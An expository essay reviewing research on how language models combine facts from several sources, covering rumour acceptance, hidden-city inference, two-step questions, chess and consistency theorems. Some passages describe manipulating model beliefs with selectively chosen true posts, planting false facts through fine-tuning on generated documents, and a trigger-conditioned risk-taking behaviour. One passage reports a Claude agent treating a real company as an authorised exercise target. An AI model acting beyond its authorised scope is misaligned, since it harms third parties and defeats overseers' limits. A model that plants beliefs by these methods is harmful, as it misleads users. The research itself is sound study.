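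The researchers collected 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had a language model rewrite each one with the same events in a different order. They then tested whether automatic checkers scored the accurate summary higher than the misleading one. A checker that can't distinguish the two scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. FActScore scored 50.5. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 64.2 when it compared the whole summary with the original text.

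Zheng and colleagues' checker, DoveScore, also compares the order of events in the summary with their order in the original. It scored 65.3, almost 15 points more than FActScore with the same underlying model, but only one point more than GPT-4o-mini given the whole text. When only a few events were out of order, it scored 57.9, slightly below the best of the other checkers. The software must therefore also work out the order correctly, which stronger models may well do better.

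### Rumours about six news events

News readers often have to infer how reports are connected. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a selection of true posts could lead models to accept a rumour that none of the posts established. They used 1,090 Twitter rumours about six events in 2014 and 2015, including the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and the crash of a Germanwings airliner. For each rumour, a language model used accurate reports of the same event to write posts that made the rumour seem plausible without stating it as fact.

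Fourteen models read the posts. Each reported its conclusions before seeing a rumour, then judged whether the posts supported it. One rumour was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. The posts placed Merabet near the start of the attack and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he had died first. No source stated this, and it was false because the gunmen had already killed others.

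Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The posts caused most of this acceptance. In a separate test with 158 of the rumours, Qwen2.5-7B judged them true 57% of the time with the posts and 0.4% of the time without them. The models were often confident too. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, at least half of all runs ended with the model accepting the rumour after rating its earlier conclusions at 80% confidence or more.

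The results don't show a consistent effect of model size. The full version of GPT-4.1 accepted 66% of the rumours and its smallest version 86%, but among the Qwen2.5 models the smallest accepted the fewest. Across versions of Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, acceptance fell from 92% for Claude 3 Haiku to 77% for the next version and 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate of all. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, and Hu and colleagues tested no leading model from 2026, so the rates for current models could be even lower.

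Accepting a rumour doesn't always mean believing something false. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga et al., 2017) defines a rumour as a report that is unverified when it appears and may turn out to be true. Of 330 rumours in the Twitter collection behind the experiment, 159 proved true, 68 proved false and 103 remained unverified (*Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, 2015).

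Hu and colleagues combined the false and unverified rumours, so the acceptance rates measure how often models endorsed a statement that the available evidence doesn't establish, whether it is true or false. Some of these judgments seem reasonable. In the Germanwings case, the posts reported that the plane had vanished from radar and gave a time of 9:39. Most people would probably connect the two, although the posts didn't say what had happened at 9:39.

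Checking the answers with more models didn't help much. Hu and colleagues ran each model five times on every rumour and took a majority vote, which still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. The five runs used the same model and the same posts, so they were not independent, and their agreement added little evidence. If they had been independent, each with a 70% chance of accepting a rumour, a majority would have accepted it 84% of the time.

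The researchers also gave a separate model the posts and all five reports and asked it to judge each rumour. It accepted between 58% and 70% of them. This was a weak test of review, because the judge was a small DeepSeek model that had accepted 77% of the rumours as a reader.

A misleading set of posts is also hard to recognize by its effect on the model. In a separate experiment with six models, Hu and colleagues removed the post that, when shown alone, had most increased a model's belief in the rumour. This reversed the model's acceptance in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. But good evidence influences a model too. In invented worlds where the researchers knew all the facts, the models' responses to individual posts varied at least as much when the posts established the conclusion as when they didn't. Three models accepted established conclusions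 at least 96% of the time, including those that required several steps, so they could combine posts correctly, but they also accepted conclusions that the combined posts didn't establish.

### The missing premise

Each of these mistakes would be a valid deduction if we added a false premise. The biography of Dick Hanley follows if the swimmer and the coach are the same man. Bengio is a famous African researcher if every famous machine learning researcher is African. Merabet was the first victim if the posts introduce people in the order they died.

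A model could correct the namesake mistakes from the passage titles, and it can correct overshadowing from the question itself, which is why giving more weight to a neglected word can help. The posts about Merabet, however, contained no information about the order of deaths, so reading them more carefully could only show that they didn't settle it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning about the *Charlie Hebdo* posts even raised acceptance in two of the models, by 3 and 7 percentage points.

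A model can also make more than one of these mistakes at once. Hu and colleagues cite an incident that Anthropic reported in September 2026. During an authorized cybersecurity exercise, a Claude agent concluded that a real company was part of the exercise because the company's name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were accessible from the exercise network. Both observations were correct, but neither showed that the agent had permission to target the company.

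### Checking for direct support

Hu and colleagues designed a monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each post, if accurate, would establish a claim on its own. If the posts strongly promote the claim but none establishes it, the monitor warns the reader and suggests the answer "uncertain".

The researchers tested this on four small open models with 158 rumours and 80 claims known to be true. A model was scored as correct if it accepted a true claim or didn't accept a rumour. The monitor improved accuracy by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the real names with fictional ones and generated new posts, the improvement was 5.6 to 13.7 points.

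These gains are less impressive than they look, because the models could answer "uncertain" only in the test with the monitor, and this counted as correct for every rumour. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the warning. A model that never accepted a claim would score 66%, because 158 of the 238 claims were rumours. With the monitor, the four models scored 68% to 77% on the version with fictional names, and each did worse on the version with real names.

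The monitor found direct support for 6% of the rumours and 39% of the true claims. It found no single post that established the other 61% of the true claims, but some of these may follow from several posts together, as the measles diagnosis followed from two doctors' notes. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to check such combinations. To establish that a plane descended rapidly, for example, it would have to compare altitude readings from different times and verify that they came from the same aircraft.

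## Combining separately learned facts correctly: hidden cities, two-step questions and chess

A learner that accepted only what a single source establishes would have avoided the false conclusion that Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack, but it would also miss every truth that follows only from several sources together. Language models find some of these truths, even when each fact comes from a different training text and the prompt repeats none of them.

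### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on short texts about a place called "City 50337". Each text gave only the distance or direction between this place and a known city, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. The place was Paris, but no text named it. The researchers trained the model on five hidden cities at once, with about 5,000 texts for each, and repeated the training ten times. When asked to name a hidden city, the models were right 56% of the time on average. When asked what people eat there and offered dishes from neighboring countries as alternatives, the models gave the right dish a probability of 57%.

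One distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known city, a second usually narrows this to two points, and a third shows which is correct. The models' distance estimates were off by 283 km on average, a little more than the distance from Paris to Brussels, so they could hardly have told Paris from Versailles by geometry alone. They probably also favored famous cities. All five hidden places were famous, but if one had been Versailles, the models would probably still have answered "Paris", a falsehood no source stated.

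Four other tasks hid different kinds of facts:

| Task | Each training text gave | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | One input and its output | A rule such as *x* + 14 | Defined most of the simple rules but struggled with complex ones |
| Coins | One toss | The coin's bias | Low accuracy, though the probabilities of 22 out of 24 models showed whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8 |
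| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed rules | Which two rules | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right values an average probability of 80% |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Putting up to 200 training texts in GPT-3.5's prompt worked less well than fine-tuning, so the models probably learned the hidden facts during training rather than when given the question.

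The scores measure how often a model answered correctly, so a wrong city and a refusal to name one count the same, although only the wrong city would be a false conclusion from combining facts. In the multiple-choice questions about pairs of rules, most failures were presumably wrong choices, and therefore false statements about the rules, even though every training example was correct.

### A constant push toward Tokyo

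Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a simple explanation for much of this learning. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called a vector, which each layer of the network adjusts. The researchers fine-tuned a small add-on to one layer of Google's Gemma 3 12B on several tasks, including the hidden cities and functions. The vectors it contributed lay almost exactly along one line whatever the text, even for a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Training a single constant vector instead, and adding it wherever the hidden city's label appeared, worked at least as well as the add-on.

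They suggest that the model already has an internal representation of a city like Tokyo, linked to what it has learned about the city's location, food and language. Moving the label toward this representation makes thousands of distance statements more probable at once, so training makes that change. The model can then answer questions about food, which the training texts never mentioned. If this is right, the model doesn't deduce the city from the distances step by step. If training moved the label toward the wrong city, the model would also answer with that city's food and language.

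This doesn't explain every case. When the researchers fine-tuned add-ons in all the layers, the model almost never identified the hidden cities and functions. The constant vectors also differed from one training run to the next and had little in common with the obvious candidate, the difference between the city's representation and the label's. In another task, the researchers trained the model to take risks only after a trigger phrase, but neither method taught it to report that it had such a trigger.

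Training can also help a model infer what explains examples it sees later. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) studied inference to the best explanation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it rained. Their training texts described three fictional chatbots without quoting any of them. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then put sample replies in the prompt, presented them as the model's own, and asked the model for its name.

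GPT-4o named Pangolin more often when given example replies in German than when given no examples. It mostly failed to name the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to name Axolotl. It was better at describing the behavior than at naming the chatbot. A failed reply could still be arguably true, since a model that introduced itself as ChatGPT would have scored nothing. The successes also depended on a guess, because other chatbots can reply in German.

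### Two-step questions answered at once

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" requires two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Combining them is a valid deduction, and models usually succeed when they can write out the intermediate step. To test whether models can combine facts stored in their weights, researchers make them answer immediately.

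A model can answer a two-step question correctly without combining the facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name with "United States" so often that it gives the right answer without working out the year. The researchers therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

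In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied cases where six open models had learned both facts but got the combined question wrong. In 41% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model, they could read the intermediate answer, such as John Lennon, from the model's internal state, but it generally appeared in later layers than when the model answered correctly. They concluded that the second step often starts too late, in layers that no longer contain the fact it needs.

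To test this, they copied the internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to finish the work. For up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This count is generous because nobody would know in advance which layers to choose. They counted any continuation other than the right name as a failure, even a phrase that named nobody.

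In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out shortcuts by inventing the facts. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate text, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training data covered 693 such trios of person, spouse and city, and included the combined question and answer for 450 of them. On the other 243, all four models did well when they could reason in writing.

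When the models had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models whose answer probabilities the researchers could measure, the right city was no more probable than one picked at random from the other answers. Training had taught the models to reply with only a city, so most of these failures were presumably wrong cities. If so, the models produced falsehoods even though every training statement was true in the invented world.

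Llama 3 8B did better than chance on the same kind of question when both facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt. It also had some success when one of the facts was real. For example, after training on the statement that the invented Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of her favorite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It gave the real fact correctly about 65% of the time, so it combined the two facts in less than a third of the cases where it could have.

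*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on a small transformer trained from scratch on invented facts. The model could use a fact as the second step of a question only if that fact had been the second step of another question in training. It could use a fact as the first step without such training. When a model answers a one-step question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers pass it on, so the upper layers don't learn from these questions to look up the fact starting from an intermediate result.

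This fits the failure with Russ and Hay, because no training question used Hay's birthplace as a second step. It may also explain the success with Scala, since ordinary text probably mentions its creator in many indirect ways. The researchers avoided the problem by making the upper and lower layers share weights and running them twice, which let the model compose facts it had learned only separately.

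### Results from 2026

Recent models are much better at two-step questions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, designed questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" so that guessing a common answer would rarely succeed. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of the three-step questions correctly, but no model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

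The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 added after the question, which let the models do more computation without reasoning in writing. Without the added numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. When Claude Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, it answered 96.8% of all the questions correctly.

Greenblatt counted any reply other than the bare answer as wrong, including replies where Gemini 3 Pro returned some reasoning, so the failures include both false answers and answers in the wrong form. A related test, in which Gemini 3 Pro had to recall several numbers and add them, gives more information about the errors. With six numbers, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the correct total, although the typical total was 288. Many of its wrong answers must therefore have been specific numbers close to the correct total.

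*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) later tested 15 open models on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", using only questions where the model knew each separate fact. Three leading models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, correctly answered 37% to 64% of the two-step questions from memory, but at most 12% of those with four or more steps. When the prompt gave the facts under invented names, mixed with irrelevant facts, all three correctly answered every two-step question and at least 94% of the three-step ones.

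These figures measure only accuracy, so they don't separate false answers from missing ones. Another of their tests asked a yes-or-no question, which leaves little room for a missing answer. The prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked whether two points were exactly three links apart. The three models were right 49% to 56% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Unless they often declined to answer yes or no, nearly half of their replies were false, although every connection in the prompt was correct.

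Smaller models have trouble with two-step questions even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt lists three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. Most models scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, so they usually gave a false year. Only the largest transformers, with eight billion weights, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

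### Computing the intermediate step or skipping it

A model can also answer a two-step question correctly without showing any sign of the first step's result. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, searched the layers of a small Llama model for these intermediate results. When the model was asked for the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared first. When it was asked for the birth year of a film's director, the director didn't appear, so the model seemed to go straight from the title to the year. Most of its correct answers clearly fit one of these two patterns. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models always complete earlier steps in earlier layers.

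The director may have been present in a form that the method couldn't detect, although a second method gave similar results. The model answered directly more often when adding one fixed vector to its representation of each question brought that representation close to the answer's. This resembles the table of weights that Peng and colleagues found between cities and countries, which was often right but also matched Indianapolis with India. But direct answers aren't necessarily less reliable, since accuracy was only weakly related to signs of the intermediate step across tasks.

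Khandelwal and Pavlick also measured how often models failed a combined question after answering both of its parts correctly. This share fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but it didn't fall between the versions with 70 billion and 405 billion weights. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model that can reason before it answers. Any reply that didn't exactly match the expected answer counted as a failure, so these figures are upper limits on the share of false answers.

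### Chess players whose mistakes cancel

Combining sources that are often wrong can also produce truths, provided their mistakes differ. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next move in human games from the chess website Lichess. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The first two reached a rating of about 1500. On such scales, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them.

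They played this well only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how software chooses among a model's possible outputs. At a temperature of 1, the software draws each move with the probability the model gives it. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

Suppose every player finds the best move in a certain position 60% of the time and otherwise plays one of several bad moves. A model that reproduces their average play gives the best move a probability of 60%. It is no better than the players at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature near 0 it plays the best move every time. The same would happen if all the games came from one inconsistent player, because the best move would still be more probable than that player's occasional mistakes.

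The paper proves that if all the sources contribute equally to every position, a model that reproduces their average exactly can't beat the best one. Its expected score is the average of the sources' scores, which can't exceed the highest. At a low temperature, the model instead picks the most popular move in each position, as in a vote. It then beats the best source if and only if these moves are better overall than that source's own play.

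The vote helped most in a few positions. Lowering the temperature of the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also chose a strong chess program's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a better player who makes random mistakes, while players rated 1500 have more weaknesses in common. Consistent with this, moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating limits. But the other two models also got no higher than about 1500, so the networks may have been too small to learn to play better.

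### Facts from unreliable and specialized sources

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the idea to facts. They simulated experts who each held a different set of correct and incorrect beliefs about an invented world, generated texts by these experts, and fine-tuned language models on the texts. In the first experiment, each of 100 experts was right about 20% of the facts. The trained model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but about 20% at temperature 1.

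The right answer can win a vote even when 80% of the experts get it wrong, because their errors are random. If 20 experts name the right city and the other 80 are spread over 50 wrong ones, no wrong city is likely to get more than a few votes. On a yes-or-no question, all 80 would give the same wrong answer and outvote the 20 who were right.

Real sources often share misconceptions, and a vote among them repeats those misconceptions. A learner can still do better than any one source if people write mainly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about codes 50% of the time, and a cryptographer has the opposite record. Across both subjects, each is right 70% of the time. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a plain average of the text is right 82% of the time. If they write equally about both, it is right only 70% of the time. In the second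 experiment, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own fields.

In the third experiment, every statement in the training text was true, but the model had to combine two facts from different experts to answer each test question. A model with a billion weights learned the separate facts almost perfectly and also saw 80,000 two-step answers whose facts came from a single expert. It then answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Rephrasing the single facts raised this to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised it to more than 60%. The score doesn't show how many of the other replies named a wrong person or place.

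### Three verdicts that fit more than one truth

Suppose a chess game depends on three critical positions, and each of three players would blunder in a different one. If 1 stands for the right move and 0 for a blunder, their records are 110, 101 and 011. A model that follows the majority vote plays the right move in all three positions, so it plays a better game than any of the players would.

The doctors' prescriptions and the damages panel's votes followed the same pattern, and in both, 111 could be a truth that every source missed or a falsehood that every source denies. A learner that has only the three verdicts receives the same input in both cases, so it can't answer 111 in one and not the other. Any rule that stops the learner from accepting the falsehood, as the disjunction postulate does, also stops it from discovering the truth. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a learner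 that answers 111 half the time gets, on average, half the gain and half the loss.

Whether the gain is worth the risk depends on how reliable the sources are and how much harm an error does. For the damages panel, where the judges' errors were independent, the break-even reliability was about 79% if a false answer does as much harm as a true one does good. If a false answer does three times as much harm, the break-even reliability rises to about 91%. These figures don't apply if the sources tend to make the same mistakes.

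The same problem occurs when a model goes beyond what its sources establish, as when Huang and colleagues' models inferred a person's language or programming language from where the person lived. Two-step questions are different because the conclusion must be true if both facts are, so a learner can avoid errors without giving up right answers. Written reasoning already prevents many of these errors, as Claude Opus 4.5's 96.8% shows. With the hidden city, avoiding errors would have meant giving up the right answer, because the models' rough distances fitted Versailles as well as Paris, and a model that waited until it could rule out every suburb would not have named Paris.

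## Whether language models meet the conditions of the theorems

The List–Pettit theorem shows that no procedure can accept every combination of judgment sets, treat all sources alike, decide each statement in the same way from the verdicts on it alone, and always return a complete and consistent result. A language model must therefore break at least one of these conditions, and the errors to expect depend on which one. A model that gives up consistency contradicts itself. A model can stay consistent by giving up independence (deciding each statement from the verdicts on it alone), but it may then assert a falsehood that every source denies, as the damages panel did.

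### Sources that disagree

A training procedure accepts any text, so it meets the condition of universal domain. But the theorem guarantees only that some combination of sources will cause a failure. A corpus of true statements, each with its date and subject filled in, would never cause one, since true statements can't contradict one another. Training isn't exempt from the theorem just because the theorem assumes complete judgment sets and real documents leave most questions open. A rule that must handle every incomplete set must handle the complete ones too.

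Actual training text contains contradictions, including within Wikipedia. A model trained on it may output a random one of the conflicting answers or the most frequent one, according to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025).

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether models favor the truth when right and wrong answers are equally common. The training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. In one version the errors were random, and in another they followed one false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov measured the right solution's share of the total probability the model assigned to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

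A model with 86 million weights scored 59% against random errors and 49% against the false rules. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth in this test. Models with about 3 billion weights, trained on a similar corpus, scored 57% and 49%. The preference for truth was slight, and it usually disappeared when the errors were systematic. The right solution scored 56%, however, against a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem.

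The preference looks much stronger if we compare the right solution only with the wrong one that appeared in the training text. The 86-million-weight model then scores 78% against random errors. It couldn't predict which error would appear, so it spread some of its probability over other wrong solutions, which this comparison leaves out. The same spreading lets a right answer win a vote among mostly mistaken experts, as in the simulations by Abreu and colleagues, and it doesn't require the learner to prefer true statements.

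Models also failed to favor true text over systematic errors in ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names consistently throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, such as every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text preferred the true version only 46% to 49% of the time.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) examined what happens inside a model after such training. The researchers invented 2,000 people and wrote a second biography for 1,000 of them, changing one fact, such as the person's university. They trained one copy of each model on all the biographies and another on all but the contradictory ones. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers, both copies grew more certain of an answer through the middle layers. In the last eight layers, the copy trained on the contradictory biographies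 became less certain.

The researchers found no component that settled conflicts in general, and they suggest that separate circuits may store the competing facts. If so, the model keeps both universities without merging the two biographies into one account. It would select one university only when asked, so different questions could produce different answers.

### How much each source counts

If we count each document as a source, next-word training roughly satisfies anonymity, the condition that all sources are treated equally, because documents of the same length have about the same influence. It doesn't satisfy the condition exactly, because the order of the training text can matter, as Feng and colleagues found with their invented verbs.

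The condition fails if we treat authors as the sources, because those who write more have more influence on the model. In Krestnikov's experiments with a consistent false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when false solutions made up 60% of the training text, and in 90% when they made up 80%.

A model can also learn that some sources are more reliable than others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) invented two sources and marked each one's statements with its own random string of letters. The statements linked meaningless aliases to famous people, for instance "xyz" to Cleopatra. The training text also included questions about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living, with answers that always agreed with the first source and contradicted the second.

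The researchers then trained the model on statements from both sources about new aliases, without questions and answers. Afterward, the model answered questions better about the aliases from the reliable source, although it had learned to predict both sources' statements equally well. The effect was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with a billion weights, and it was larger when the marker indicated reliability more accurately.

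One result doesn't fit the simple explanation that the model relies more on the reliable source. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better with statements from a third, unfamiliar source than with those from the reliable one. They couldn't explain this, and it didn't happen when they trained the model on all the data together.

The signs of reliability in ordinary text are subtler than a random string. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful authors share recognizable features, from which a model can infer a "truthful persona". *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers another explanation, which doesn't depend on particular words being associated with truth. In its experiments, a small transformer memorized its training data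 and later began to represent truth as a hidden variable.

*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes a more direct kind of source weighting in models that process both images and text. These models associate news outlets with different levels of credibility, which the study compares with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The study covers only eight outlets and warns that someone could exploit the effect by attaching a trusted outlet's identity to false content.

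Yet credible names don't always make a difference. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned models on 40,000 generated documents that presented a false statement as fact, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Replacing the documents' invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, had no clear effect on how readily the model adopted the falsehood. However, the documents all agreed with each other, and nothing in the fine-tuning showed which experts were usually right. The models in the experiment with aliases had such evidence, because the answers confirmed one source and contradicted the other.

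Weighting sources unequally doesn't remove the impossibility. List reports a theorem by Pauly and van Hees that only dictatorships remain if we drop anonymity and keep the other conditions. This applies to the same lists of statements as the List–Pettit theorem, including the contract list. A model that trusts medical journals more than blogs, but still combines several journals, has no dictator, so it must break another condition besides anonymity.

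### Whether the answers fit together

The next-word objective does not directly require a model's answers to be consistent with one another. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) shows this by rewriting the objective as a logical formula. The formula is a long conjunction that requires only that each word in the training text be a good continuation of the words before it. A model may learn from the text that "alcohol" can follow "When driving, it is not safe to drink", but the formula does not require it to reject "alcohol" when the "not" is missing.

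A model could still learn such connections because they help it predict text. But when Richardson and colleagues tested pretrained models on negation, mutually exclusive statements and other kinds of consistency, the models did poorly. On some tests, larger models did worse than smaller ones.

Models trained further as assistants do better. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) took 350 logic questions and restated each in several ways. One restatement was the contrapositive, which turns "if it rained, the street is wet" into "if the street is not wet, it did not rain". Others used double negatives or the passive voice. The table gives the share of original questions that each model answered correctly and the share for which its answers were consistent across the question and its restatements.

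| Model | Original question correct | Whole family consistent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini answered nearly all the original questions correctly but was inconsistent in two in five families. If it had answered each of the roughly five questions in a family correctly 98.9% of the time, independently, it would have been consistent in about 95% of families. The restatements must therefore have been harder, especially the contrapositives, where its consistency was only 72.4%. All these models now have successors, which may do better.

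Language models' probabilities can also be inconsistent. "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone, and *OptimismBench* (2026) found that three of five models never broke this rule in English, while the other two broke it in 5% and 10% of cases. On tests where increasing some factor should move a probability in a particular direction, all five models moved it the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases.

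*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven leading models follow the law of total probability. For example, if a model puts the chance of rain at 50%, and the chance that a match is canceled at 60% if it rains and 10% if it doesn't, it should put the overall chance of cancellation at 35%. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold among the models. Persistent incoherence occurred on particular questions. It was unrelated to how long the models reasoned, but it was a sign that their estimates were wrong.

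Exact coherence is extremely rare inside models. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' beliefs from their internal states and checked whether conditional and unconditional beliefs fit together. For every model and subject, at most 0.206% of the cases were fully coherent. This standard is very strict, because a case fails if it breaks any of four inequalities by even a tiny amount.

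Models therefore don't meet the consistency condition, but we can't tell from this whether they meet independence. A model may contradict itself only because it has trouble with double negatives. To test independence, we have to change what the sources state about one question and see whether the model's answers to connected questions change too.

### Teaching a model one new fact

Slocum and colleagues ran a test close to this one while looking for ways to update what a model knows. They compared several methods on 24 false statements. One method, mechanistic editing, directly changes the weights that seem to link a subject to a fact about it, such as cake baking to 350°F. To look for consequences of the new fact, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the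 ovens run.

Mechanistic editing often changed one aspect of a fact but not the rest of what needed to change. This resembles a rule that satisfies independence. If the members of a group change their minds about the oven temperature but not about the maintenance budget, such a rule changes only the verdict on the temperature, even if the two verdicts become inconsistent with each other.

Fine-tuning on the 40,000 documents worked much better. The models used 450°F in their software and took it into account in their estimates. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law even changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

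These models don't satisfy independence if they worked out the consequences of the false statement themselves. But the training documents came from a detailed description of a world where the statement was true, and that description included some of its implications. When the researchers trained on paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents, the models repeated the false statement just as readily but applied it less well in other contexts. Some of the consequences may therefore have changed because the training text covered them, as they would under independence. The models' answers about the planets are better evidence of inference, since they are several steps away from the law of gravity.

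The models could also apply a new fact in one setting and reject it in another. The model with the altered law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when the researchers asked the model to criticize a text that stated it.

### Step-by-step reasoning as a premise-based rule

When a model reasons in writing, it answers some questions first, and those answers affect every word that follows. This resembles a premise-based rule, or more closely what List calls a sequential priority procedure. In that procedure, a group votes on statements in a fixed order, and its earlier verdicts override any later majority that contradicts them.

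Such a procedure makes answers consistent but not necessarily true. In the test with restated questions, reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%, but its accuracy on the original questions fell from 98.9% to 96.0%. GPT-5.4 became less accurate and no more consistent. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) proposes judging simple statements first and then combining the results by explicit logical rules. This method also improves consistency but does not guarantee that the initial judgments are correct.

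A wrong premise can then persist through a lot of reasoning. Slocum and colleagues prompted a fine-tuned Qwen model to think critically about its answers and look for contradictions, for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F. Across the subjects tested, the models' answers switched between the false view and the true one in at most 10% of cases, and on the more plausible subjects the switches were usually toward the false view.

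A model can reject a premise when the conclusion looks absurd, which a strict premise-based rule doesn't allow. If it rarely does so, it faces the same risk as the damages panel. Reasoning may then remove a contradiction by producing a false conclusion that every source denies, whereas a model that answered each question separately would have agreed with the sources on the conclusion.

### Leaving questions open

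A model that can answer "I don't know" doesn't have to meet the completeness condition. But abstention alone doesn't avoid the impossibility. List reports that if the group must still accept everything on the list that follows from what it has accepted, then for many lists only oligarchies meet the other conditions. In an oligarchy, the group adopts the verdicts that a fixed set of members all share and leaves everything else open.

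To avoid this, a learner must sometimes refuse to draw a valid conclusion. Suppose ten judges hear the contract case, and the court accepts whatever more than two-thirds of them accept. Six judges find both a contract and a breach, two find only a contract, and two find only a breach. The contract and the breach each get eight votes, so the court accepts both. Liability follows from these two findings, but only six judges accept it and four deny it, so the court leaves the question open. The court's findings are consistent, but it can't explain why it didn't draw the conclusion that follows from them.

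Language models, like the court, often don't draw the conclusion that follows from their premises, since they fail many two-step questions after answering both parts correctly. Unlike the models, the court has a reason not to draw it, because the conclusion has weaker support than the premises.

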